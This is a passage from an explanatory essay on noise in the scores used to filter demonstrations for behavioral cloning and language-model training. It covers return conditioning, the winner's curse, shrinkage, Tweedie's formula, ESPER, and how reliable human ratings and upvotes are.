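where α is the smallest chance, in any situation, of achieving the requested return. If p and α are both 0.1, the first expression is 1.8 times (1/N)^(1/4) and the second is 10 times. On paper, then, return conditioning looks worse. The factor 1/α allows for a model that learns common low returns well and the rare high ones badly. But both expressions are upper limits, so they can't settle which method does better in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to win when low-return episodes still teach the model something useful about the environment, although it may need a larger model to learn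 how actions vary with the return.

On simulated robots, the extra information seems to help little. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the two methods on nine D4RL datasets, with each episode's whole reward moved to its last step. Clones of the top 10% averaged 78.2 and the Decision Transformer 75.4, and the clones scored higher on seven datasets. The Decision Transformer's average fell to 72.9 when it was trained on only the top 10%. Omori and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned something from the poor episodes, but scores varied between runs by more than this drop. The Decision Transformer also took about three times as long to train as the filtered clone. Its advantage in Atari may therefore depend on data being scarce and hard to learn from.

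Developers of large robot models have nevertheless adopted labels. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and makes espresso. A second model estimates whether each action improved on what usually happens from that situation, and the robot model trains on all the data with these estimates as labels. The developers rejected methods that weight good actions more heavily because these ignore much of the data and so amount to filtering. The full system more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. It also learned from new practice and human corrections, so the labels account for only part of the improvement.

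### Language models trained on unfiltered web text

The most radical version of the argument concerns language models, whose developers usually filter web text heavily before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which data gives the best model if computing power is no constraint. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it:

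| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, often passing over the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that unfiltered text would ever overtake the four looser filters. Unfiltered text was the worst choice when computing power was limited, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training.

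The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse only because so little text remained. Mohri and colleagues checked this with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

They then added two kinds of junk. The first was random strings of letters, which contain nothing to learn. The small model did worse with this junk, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The second was extra web pages with their words shuffled. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Even then, it was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages may help because they keep related words together. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

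The result is less certain to hold for the whole web. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training runs, and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text.

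Until then, they expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited. Earlier work described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, is consistent with this. In that work, training for up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat a single pass over an unfiltered collection ten times as large.

### Why unlabeled cloning is different

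A cloned policy has to act, and it acts as its demonstrators did, while a language model in these tests only has to predict text that someone else wrote. A perfect clone of all thousand game episodes in the earlier example would average only about 50 points, however much data and computing power went into it, compared with about 65 for a perfect clone of the top hundred. More data and computing power therefore favor filtering here, whereas in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues they favor keeping everything.

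A clone that always takes the most common action, instead of copying the proportions in the data, is an exception. If seven players out of ten take the correct turn and the other three each make a different mistake, the clone takes the correct turn every time. The clone still makes mistakes when most players make the same one.

The shuffling experiment shows why bad data does less harm to prediction than to cloning. Adding twice as much shuffled text as normal text improved the 330-million-parameter model's predictions on average, but not for the first word of a document, when there is no evidence yet of whether the text is shuffled. After a few words there is enough evidence, and what the model learned from shuffled text can stop affecting its predictions on normal text. A clone's first move comes from the same mixture of good and bad players, and nobody supplies a good opening for it to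 continue. If it starts badly, it soon reaches situations like those of poor players, where it has learned to play as they did.

Mohri and colleagues themselves expect harm from data that gives wrong answers in familiar situations, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. Their simplified model of training shows when a filter helps. Let P be the share of right answers among training examples similar to the question, and let k be a wrong example's chance of passing the filter divided by a right example's chance. After filtering, the share of right answers is

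P / (P + (1 − P)k).

The filter helps if k is below 1, and helps most when wrong answers are common. In a small check of web pages about astronomy, about 14 pages supported the correct answer to a test question for every one that contradicted it. With P at 0.94 and k at 0.25, filtering would raise the share of right answers only to 0.98. If half of the demonstrators choose the wrong action in some situation, the same filter raises the share of right actions from 0.5 to 0.8. Poor demonstrations are wrong answers in this sense, so the theory that explains why web text needs no filter also predicts that cloning needs one.

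A recording of a robot arm sliding a lid along a table is a poor demonstration of lifting. When Zhou and colleagues added such recordings to their lifting data, the clone's lifting score fell from 0.823 to 0.580. They also tried three offline reinforcement learning methods, which rescored all the data by the lifting reward. Their scores changed by less than 0.05, and two improved. The method that improved most learns to predict how the world responds to actions, and the lid obeys the same physics whatever task the arm is performing.

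Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, compared labeled and unlabeled data more directly. They trained robots to stack bowls and to hang up a key, starting with 100 clean demonstrations of each task, then added 100 that eventually succeeded but contained many errors and retries. Without labels, the extra data made almost no difference. The success rate went from 46.7% to 50.0% for the bowls and from 6.7% to 3.3% for the key, a difference of one attempt out of 30 in each case. When a label marked whether each moment made progress, the rates were 90.0% for the bowls and 56.7% for the key.

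That is good evidence for labeling any poor data that is kept, but weaker evidence against filtering, because the main comparison includes no robot trained only on the moments marked as good. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter using the same labels could also keep the useful recoveries from mistakes.

The labels also had to be accurate. Wang and colleagues tried an older approach that predicts a numerical score for progress and labels a moment as good if the score rises far enough. Small errors near the threshold then flip the label. Robots trained with these labels succeeded 50.0% of the time with the bowls and 26.7% with the key. When a model predicted the labels directly, the success rates rose to 70.0% and 40.0%. The robot's policy received the labels in the same way in both cases.

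## The case for correcting the score before filtering

In the robot tests by Wang and colleagues, more accurate labels raised the success rate even though the recordings stayed the same. People who want to correct scores before filtering make a similar argument about rankings. A filter keeps the highest-ranked demonstrations, so if much of the ranking is due to luck, moving the threshold can't help much, while a more accurate score helps at almost any threshold.

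The difference is very large in Russo's example of 100 slot machines, only one of which is good. With the best threshold on single plays, the clone chooses the good machine about 3% of the time and earns about 0.51 per play on average. If the data instead contain 20 plays of each machine and the researcher scores every play by its machine's average payout, the good machine will almost certainly have the highest average. The top 1% of plays will then be its 20 plays, and a clone trained on them earns 0.9 on average.

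Correcting the score also makes strict thresholds safe. In Russo's formula, a filter lowers the average return only if actions with higher average returns are less likely to pass. That can't happen when the score is the action's average return.

Slot machines are an easy case because the same action occurs many times in the data. Most demonstrations are unique, so a researcher has to estimate the noise in their scores and correct for it less directly.

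### Scoring the winners again

The simplest way to measure the noise is to score the selected demonstrations again, with chance events redrawn or with new raters who haven't seen the first scores. The new noise didn't affect the selection and averages zero, so the new mean estimates the group's mean skill. Suppose the dataset averages 50, and the top hundred episodes average 80 the first time and 65 the second. They have lost 15 points of a 30-point lead. In the normal model, the fraction of the lead lost estimates 1 − r, so the reliability here is about 0.5. With a hundred new scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.05.

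If the noise isn't normal, the share lost may change with the cut-off, but the new mean still estimates the skill of the kept group. A researcher can therefore score the top 1%, 5% and 10% again and compare the results. In the earlier example of steady and erratic players, the top 9% averaged 2.9 on their first scores but would average 0.13 on new ones, below the unfiltered average of 0.5. The comparison shows at which cut-offs heavy tails and unequal noise do harm, without an estimate of the tail's shape. Choosing the best of the three cut-offs by their new scores brings back a winner's curse, but only a small one if the new samples are large.

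Developers have the same problem when they choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on 36 questions. With so few questions, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. When the developers measured again on 500 samples, the highest accuracies fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighboring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. One conclusion, about which version was the best of its family, still held.

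A second score can fall for reasons other than luck. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) reports on a robot checkpoint that the developers selected because it succeeded in 24 of 36 attempts. On new layouts it succeeded in 18 of 36, while the checkpoints saved just before and after it succeeded in 20 and 21. The selection attempts had used the same layouts as the training recordings, so the model may have specialized in them. A second measurement isolates luck only if every other condition stays the same. Running a finished clone in new episodes is a convenient check, but the clone may also score below its demonstrations because it copied them badly.

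If each demonstration already has several ratings, no new ones are needed. A researcher can rank the demonstrations by half of the ratings and use the other half to measure the skill of the top-ranked ones. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this test to checkpoints. It selects one on half of the test items, measures its gain on both halves, and takes the difference as the inflation caused by selection. The ratings used for checking must not have influenced the choice, so *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) repeats the whole selection on one part of the data before evaluating it on the rest.

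Another approach is to simulate how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) did this for a method that searches for better prompts. The simulation took the score differences between two prompts on 100 questions and subtracted their average so that no real improvement remained. It then flipped the signs of the differences at random and kept the best of nine simulated prompts. Over 20,000 repetitions, the median gain from luck was 2.6 points, and 5% of the gains exceeded 4.6. The actual gain was 6.0 points, of which 4.4 remained on new questions. A different method, tested on the same kind of questions, accepted an edit that raised a measure of accuracy from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection questions but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones.

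### Averaging several scores

If single scores are too noisy, the obvious remedy is to average several. Averaging n independent scores of the same demonstration leaves the variance of skill unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n. The reliability of the average is therefore

r_n = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. Averaging four ratings instead of using one raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 0.2 to 0.5.

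In the normal model, the mean skill of the kept group is proportional to the square root of reliability. With r = 0.5 and skill measured in standard deviations, the top tenth by a single rating has a mean skill of 1.24, and the top tenth by an average of four ratings has 1.57. To reach 1.57 with single ratings, the researcher would have to keep only the top 3.4%. With r = 0.2, averaging four ratings raises the mean skill of the top tenth from 0.78 to 1.24. To reach 1.24 with single ratings, the researcher would have to keep only about the top 0.7%, which leaves about one-fourteenth as many demonstrations to learn from.

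This comparison ignores the cost of the ratings. Suppose a researcher can afford a thousand ratings and needs a hundred good answers. Rating a thousand answers once and keeping the top tenth gives a mean skill of 1.24 when r = 0.5. Rating 250 answers four times each and keeping the top 40% gives 0.86. Single ratings still give the higher mean when r = 0.2, at 0.78 compared with 0.68. Repeated ratings are a better use of money when the supply of demonstrations is fixed, or when a new demonstration costs much more than a rating. A compromise is to rate everything once and then rate only the leading candidates again.

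Averaging also works poorly when noise is heavy-tailed, as with rare, large bonuses, and the median is often a better summary. If one episode in a hundred gets a bonus of 10 points, a single bonus among four scores still raises their average by 2.5. The median of three scores includes a bonus only if at least two of them do, which happens about three times in 10,000.

### Ranking demonstrators instead of episodes

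A recorded game can't be rerun with different random events, but the same player often recorded other games. Luck averages out over many games, so a researcher can rank players by their average score and keep all the games of the best ones.

Averaging a player's scores over many episodes removes luck, but it also removes the differences in skill between that player's good and bad episodes. Suppose a share b of the variance in skill comes from lasting differences between players, and the rest from differences between each player's own episodes. With many episodes per player, the player's average has a correlation of √b with the skill of a single episode, while the episode's own score has a correlation of √r. Ranking players therefore works better than ranking episodes if b is greater than r. With r = 0.5, ranking episodes gives a top tenth with a mean skill of 1.24. Ranking players gives 1.57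 when b is 0.8, but only 0.78 when b is 0.2.

In the Key-to-Door experiment, b was zero because every demonstrator moved at random. Ranking them would have achieved nothing, but selecting the few successful episodes worked well.

The two scores work best when combined. The combined score is the player's average plus a fraction of the amount by which the episode beat it. That fraction is the share of the variation within a player's episodes that comes from skill. If r and b are both 0.5, the fraction is one third, and selecting the top tenth by the combined score gives a mean skill of 1.43, compared with 1.24 for either score alone.

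### Shrinking unreliable scores

Some demonstrations have more reliable scores than others, perhaps because more people rated them. Shrinkage allows for this by pulling each score toward the average in proportion to its unreliability. Let skill be normal with mean μ and variance σ_V², and let demonstration i have a score u_i with normal noise of variance s_i². The most probable skill v minimizes

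(v − μ)² / σ_V² + (u_i − v)² / s_i².

The first term penalizes unusual levels of skill and the second penalizes unusual luck. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = μ + r_i(u_i − μ), where r_i = σ_V² / (σ_V² + s_i²).

Because the distribution is normal, this most probable value is also the expected skill. The formula is the same as for equal noise, except that each demonstration has its own reliability.

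Shrinkage can reverse the order of two demonstrations. Suppose answers average 50 points and skill has a standard deviation of 10. One answer has a score of 90 from a single rater, whose noise has a standard deviation of 20. Its reliability is 0.2, so its expected skill is 58. Another answer averages 70 over 16 such raters, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 5. Its reliability is 0.8, so its expected skill is 66. Correcting the scores before filtering therefore ranks the second answer above the first, even though its raw score is 20 points lower.

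If all the scores are equally noisy and shrink toward the same average, their order doesn't change, because the formula multiplies each score's distance from the average by the same number. A filter for the top tenth therefore keeps the same demonstrations, though shrinkage still corrects how good the researcher should expect them to be. To change the selection, the correction has to use information beyond the score, such as the number of raters, the player's identity or the level's difficulty.

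*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about experiments that compare several versions of a product or policy. It separates error in the chosen version's estimated value from regret, which is how much worse that version is than the best one. In the paper's simulations, uncorrected averages were best for choosing a version. For estimating the chosen version's value, cross-fitting (choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another) worked best when the versions were equally or almost equally good, and uncorrected averages worked best when the differences were large. No method was best for every purpose, partly because removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable.

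### Tweedie's formula

The shrinkage formula assumes that skill is normally distributed, which is doubtful for a dataset that mixes beginners and experts. Tweedie's formula needs only the noise to be normal. If f(u) is the density of the observed scores, then

E[V | U = u] = u + σ_X² · (d/du) log f(u).

This is because f is an average of normal curves, one for each level of skill v. Differentiating a curve centered on v multiplies its height at u by (v − u)/σ_X². The slope of log f at u is therefore the average of (v − u)/σ_X² among demonstrations that scored u. Multiplying by σ_X² and adding u gives their average skill.

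The correction follows Galton's reasoning about exceptional men. Where the density of scores falls steeply, many more demonstrations have slightly lower skill than slightly higher skill, so a given score more often comes from good luck than from bad, and the formula lowers it. Where the density is rising, as it might just below the typical score of a large group of experts, the formula raises scores.

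Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) proposes it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. Geneticists use it when they select the variants with the strongest apparent effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* emphasizes that the formula works without knowing how the true effects are distributed. This answers part of Ben-Haim's question about where the probability distributions should come from, since the researcher can estimate f from the scores.

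The formula still needs a separate estimate of the noise variance, usually from repeated scores. It also needs the slope of the density among the highest scores, where there is the least data. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that Efron's method also assumes independent estimates, an assumption that fails if one harsh rater scored a whole batch of answers.

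With equal noise, Tweedie's formula also leaves the ranking unchanged, because expected skill changes with the score at a rate of Var(V | U = u)/σ_X², which is never negative. But the formula can show how skilled the kept group is at each cut-off, which helps in choosing one. Extensions of the formula can change the order. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) covers scores with unequal noise. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) estimates the density separately for different values of other variables, so two episodes with the same score could receive different corrections if their players had different amounts of experience.

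### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

A simpler correction ranks each demonstration by its score minus a multiple of the standard deviation of its noise. A multiple of 1.64 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 57 for the answer that scored 90 from one rater and 62 for the answer that averaged 70 over 16 raters. The second answer therefore ranks first, as it does after shrinkage.

The bound requires no estimate of how skill is distributed, but this can make it too cautious. Suppose skill in the same example has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, so that scores of 90 are often deserved. Shrinkage then estimates the first answer's skill at 78 and the second's at 69, while the bounds remain 57 and 62. Someone who wants the highest average skill should choose the first answer, even though its bound is lower. The bound suits people who would rather miss a good demonstration than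 include a bad one.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) applies similar caution to whole policies. Its method uses data in which an existing policy assigned treatments at random to find a new policy with both a large expected gain and a good chance of passing a significance test on separate data. When the choice is between treatment and no treatment, the most efficient policies change each person's probability of treatment in proportion to the expected effect divided by the variance of its estimate, until the probability reaches 0 or 1.

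In one of the paper's examples, treatment helps two people equally, but one person's outcomes have ten times the standard deviation of the other's. Always treating both gives an expected gain of only about 2 standard errors. Always treating the person with steadier outcomes, and changing the other's probability of treatment by a hundredth as much, gives about 10. The policy most likely to pass the test stays close to the old one, and policies with a larger expected gain are less likely to pass. This suggests that a clone should move furthest from typical behavior where the scores are most reliable, whereas an ordinary filter gives noisy and reliable scores the same weight.

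### Removing luck from returns with ESPER

All of these corrections treat a score as a single number. In a game, a recording also shows what the player did and what happened next, which can help separate skill from luck. ESPER, the method that Paster and colleagues introduced in *You Can't Count on Luck*, uses this information in three steps:

1. A model sorts trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help a second model predict the player's actions, and penalizes clusters that help a third model predict how the game responds to those actions. The third model trains to exploit any trace of luck in the clusters, and the first trains to remove it.
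2. Another model learns the average return of each cluster from each situation. This average replaces the return that the player actually collected.
3. A model like the Decision Transformer trains on all the data with the new labels, and the user requests a high return as before.

In the three-action gambling game, the training penalizes a cluster of only winning gambles because it would reveal the game's next response. Wins and losses of the same gamble therefore have to share a cluster, whose average return is −2.5 for the better gamble. Only the safe action then has a label of 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it.

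The table compares ESPER with a Decision Transformer trained on the original returns. In each game, no policy can average more than 1.

| Game | Original returns | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues used the corrected returns as labels, but a filter could use them too. In the gambling game, where the demonstrator chose each action a third of the time, the top third of episodes by corrected return would all be safe ones. However, the correction depends on the quality of the learned clusters. If the third model is too weak to detect some form of luck, that luck stays in the labels. And if almost every trajectory is unique, each average depends on how well the model groups similar ones.

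Many later methods estimate the value of actions instead of forming clusters. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (2025) uses these estimates to give better actions more weight in training. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) first checks which parts of the recent history are a reliable basis for choosing an action, then ranks only the actions those parts suggest.

Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, tested one method of this type in a simulated mobile phone network. The training data contained 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. Because the phone users moved at random, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by luck. The researchers compared a Decision Transformer, a critic-guided version that also learns to predict the expected return of each action, and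 CQL. They then added random fading of the radio signal, which made the rewards noisier without changing how the network behaved. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the results were:

| Method | Without fading | With fading |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 81.5 | 47.7 |
| Critic-guided version | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| CQL | 84.8 | 94.0 |

Each average comes from 30 test episodes and has a standard error of about 9 to 12 points. The 33-point gap between the two transformers under fading is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the critic-guided version and CQL are too close to tell apart. Data quality also mattered less to methods that estimate value. When Helson and colleagues removed half of the expert episodes from the data without fading, the Decision Transformer lost 22 points, the critic-guided version 15 and CQL only 3.

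### Errors that every rater shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one score to the next. Suppose that an answer's rating is the sum of its true quality, a bias that all raters share (such as a liking for confident prose) and the individual rater's noise, and that all three are independent and have equal variance. The correlation with true quality is 0.58 for a single rating and 0.67 for the average of four, and it can't exceed 0.71 however many ratings are averaged. Scoring the winners again doesn't reveal the shared bias, because the new raters have it too. Reliability estimated this way would be 0.67, although true quality accounts for only a third of the variance in single ratings.

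*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such errors can become when a predictive model supplies the scores. The researchers simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. They used a standard method: they trained a model to predict who would find work where, chose the assignments with the best predictions, and used predictions again to estimate the gains, which came out at around 60%. Studies of real refugee programs had used similar methods to report gains of 22% to 75%. One of the teams behind those studies has since made new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes.

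Bastani and colleagues prove that training one model to make the choices and another, on separate data, to evaluate them can fail to prevent this, even when both models are accurate on average. Many researchers expect the separation to work, but two models can make the same systematic mistakes if they are too simple in the same way, or if both pull their estimates toward zero where data are scarce. Shrinkage can itself cause such mistakes when it pulls scores toward the wrong average.

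A researcher who filters answers with one reward model and checks them with another faces the same risk if both were trained on similar ratings. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating policies on observed outcomes instead of predicted ones. For a clone, that means letting it play the game, running its code or checking its answers against the facts.

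## How noisy are human ratings and upvotes

Much of the text that developers want a model to imitate, such as advice, explanations and stories, has no outcome to check, so its score has to come from people's ratings or votes. How strictly developers should filter by that score depends on how reliable it is and whether its errors vary with the text's content.

### How far raters agree

Many studies of ratings report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. The ICC for a single rater is the reliability r. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people judged how accurately, subtly and coherently language models interpreted what someone said, and one person's rating had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability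 and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counseling sessions, and one expert's rating had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth. Averaging the ratings of 15 experts would raise the reliability to about 0.8 on the four scales, but only to 0.30 on the fifth.

The two studies' results differ partly because they define noise differently. Differences in leniency between raters count as noise in the counseling figures but not in the figures for interpretations. These differences don't affect how answers rank if every rater scores every answer. In most large datasets, however, different people score different answers, so answers that happen to get lenient raters rank higher.

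Datasets for training language models more often record which of two answers a rater prefers, and their developers report how often raters agree. If skill and noise are normal, a short calculation converts agreement into reliability. Each rater perceives the difference in skill between the two answers plus some noise of their own, and the perceptions of two raters have a correlation of r. Two such perceptions behave like the positions of a random point in the plane along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(r). The raters disagree only if the point lies in one of the two wedges where one position is positive and the other negative. These wedges take up a share arccos(r)/π of the circle, so if raters agree a share A of the time,

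r = cos(π(1 − A)).

Agreement of 50% means a reliability of zero, and agreement of 75% means 0.71.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.62. Reliability was about 0.71 for reports on law and 0.52 for reports on the arts. Before the comparison, Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept only the two best for each question. The same experts would probably have been more reliable in an unfiltered pool, where quality varies more.

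Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The share was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some people may have switched to "about the same", which counted as a disagreement, so the formula may underestimate reliability here. Still, a good part of the disagreement between raters probably doesn't reflect differences in taste, since the same person's judgment varies from day to day.

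The table converts these figures and adds *TaP* (2025), whose raters agreed almost 80% of the time. *TaP* gives 60% to 75% as a comparison. The last column uses the normal model to show the mean skill, in standard deviations, of the top tenth of answers when they are ranked by one such judgment. This would be 1.755 if the score measured skill perfectly.

| What people judged | Reliability of one judgment | Mean skill of the top tenth |
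|---|---|---|
| Counseling sessions, four scales | 0.20–0.26 | 0.78–0.89 |
| Interpretations written by models | 0.49–0.55 | 1.23–1.30 |
| Pairs of answers, same person three days later | 0.54 | 1.29 |
| Pairs of research reports | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Pairs of answers in *TaP* | 0.81 | 1.58 |

Luck makes up roughly 40% to 50% of a top answer's lead for the kinds of judgment in the middle of the table, close to the half assumed in the game example. It makes up about three-quarters for the counseling sessions.

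Much higher figures exist, but they usually measure something different. The raters in *IndoPref* (2025) agreed almost perfectly on whether an Indonesian answer was relevant (0.965 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and nearly as well on its fluency (0.862), but an answer can be relevant and fluent without being good. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six different tests. The group's average was highly reliable over all 150 items, but Li and colleagues warn that pooling the tests hides large differences between them. If a dataset mixes easy distinctions with hard ones, its overall reliability will overstate the reliability of ratings on the hard ones.

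A top-percentile filter relies on the highest ratings, where raters may agree least. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained raters scored Korean answers from 1 to 5, using a scoring guide and an example of a perfect answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest for the lowest score and fell steadily as scores rose. Some of this pattern could come from how often raters used each score, since they agree by chance more often on common scores. If the pattern is real, ratings are more reliable for removing bad answers than for identifying the best ones, which favors a moderate cut-off.

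### Errors that depend on the text

Random disagreement among raters only makes filtering by rating less effective, but many rating errors depend on what the text contains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common ones: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent wrong answers. A model trained to imitate the top-rated answers would learn to write long, confident answers.

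Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings used to align language models. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not have averaged out the error. The raters were judging questions of value, on which many people have no settled opinion, so ratings of whether an explanation is clear may be more reliable.

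Some disagreement between raters reflects differences in taste rather than error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments of each example for open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and found that people often split over which of two good answers was better. In such cases the average rating describes the average taste, and filtering by it keeps the answers that the fewest people dislike, which may or may not be what a developer wants. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed.

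### What an upvote measures

Voters can usually see how others have voted, so their votes are often not independent ratings. If they were, the total for a popular post, which gets hundreds or thousands of votes, would be almost perfectly reliable. Even a single-vote reliability of 0.05 would give an average of 500 votes a reliability of 0.96.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured how an early vote affects a comment's later ratings on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave randomly chosen comments an upvote or a downvote as soon as the comments appeared and left the others alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect, because they also prompted other readers to upvote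 the comment. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

Since the first vote was random, its whole effect is noise. But one such vote has a limited effect on which comments a rating filter selects. Comments given a positive first vote were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating, so if half of all comments got one, they would make up 57% of the very highly rated comments. On a real site, every later vote can have a similar effect, and these effects can add up.

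Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, showed how far the effects of social influence can add up by running the same music market eight times in parallel. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else was assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so any difference between the worlds beyond ordinary sampling error came from people influencing each other.

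Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular, unpopular songs less popular, and the outcome harder to predict. All three effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them at random in a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

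How unpredictable the top songs were depended on the measure of success. By share of downloads, the best songs were the most unpredictable, since a good song might be a hit in one world and a much bigger hit in another. By rank, songs of middling quality were the most unpredictable. A percentile filter uses only rank, so download counts are less misleading at the very top than their large swings suggest. A moderate cut-off falls among songs whose ranks are noisier, although mistakes there also matter less if the songs are of similar quality.

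False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* secretly inverted the popularity counts in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real as later listeners followed the counts, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

Reddit votes contain little information about what people like. In a 2018 experiment, Glenski and colleagues showed people pairs of images from a Reddit forum and asked which they preferred. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, reanalyzed the answers and found that people chose the image with more net upvotes only about 57% of the time. They calculated that polling 2.39 people would predict the next person's choice equally well. A poll of three people was therefore more informative than the votes, although most of the images had received hundreds or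 thousands of them. Taste in images varies a great deal, which limits any prediction of one person's choice, but it limits the poll in the same way as the votes.

Votes also reflect who wrote the text. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that comments on news articles received more upvotes relative to downvotes if they were positive in tone or if their authors had more followers. A model trained to imitate the top comments can copy their tone but not their authors' follower counts. Popular authors may write better comments, though, so their extra votes may not all be noise.

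### Exposure, timing and logarithms

The number of upvotes a text gets is roughly the number of people who saw it (its exposure) times the share of them who upvoted it (its appeal), so even a good answer gets few upvotes if few people see it. Exposure depends on the hour of posting, the size of the forum and the site's ranking, which shows popular posts to more people. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which researchers used a program to vote at random on new Reddit posts for five months. They concluded that such sites need protection against people who manipulate what others read and recommend.

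Because exposure multiplies appeal, vote counts are very skewed, and a few posts have far more votes than the rest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

log(votes) = log(appeal) + log(exposure),

which is U = V + X again. Suppose that both terms are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for log appeal and 1 for log exposure. The reliability of the log score is then 0.2. The top tenth of posts have about 7.1 times as many votes as a typical post, because 4.8 times as many people saw them and 1.5 times as large a share of those people upvoted them.

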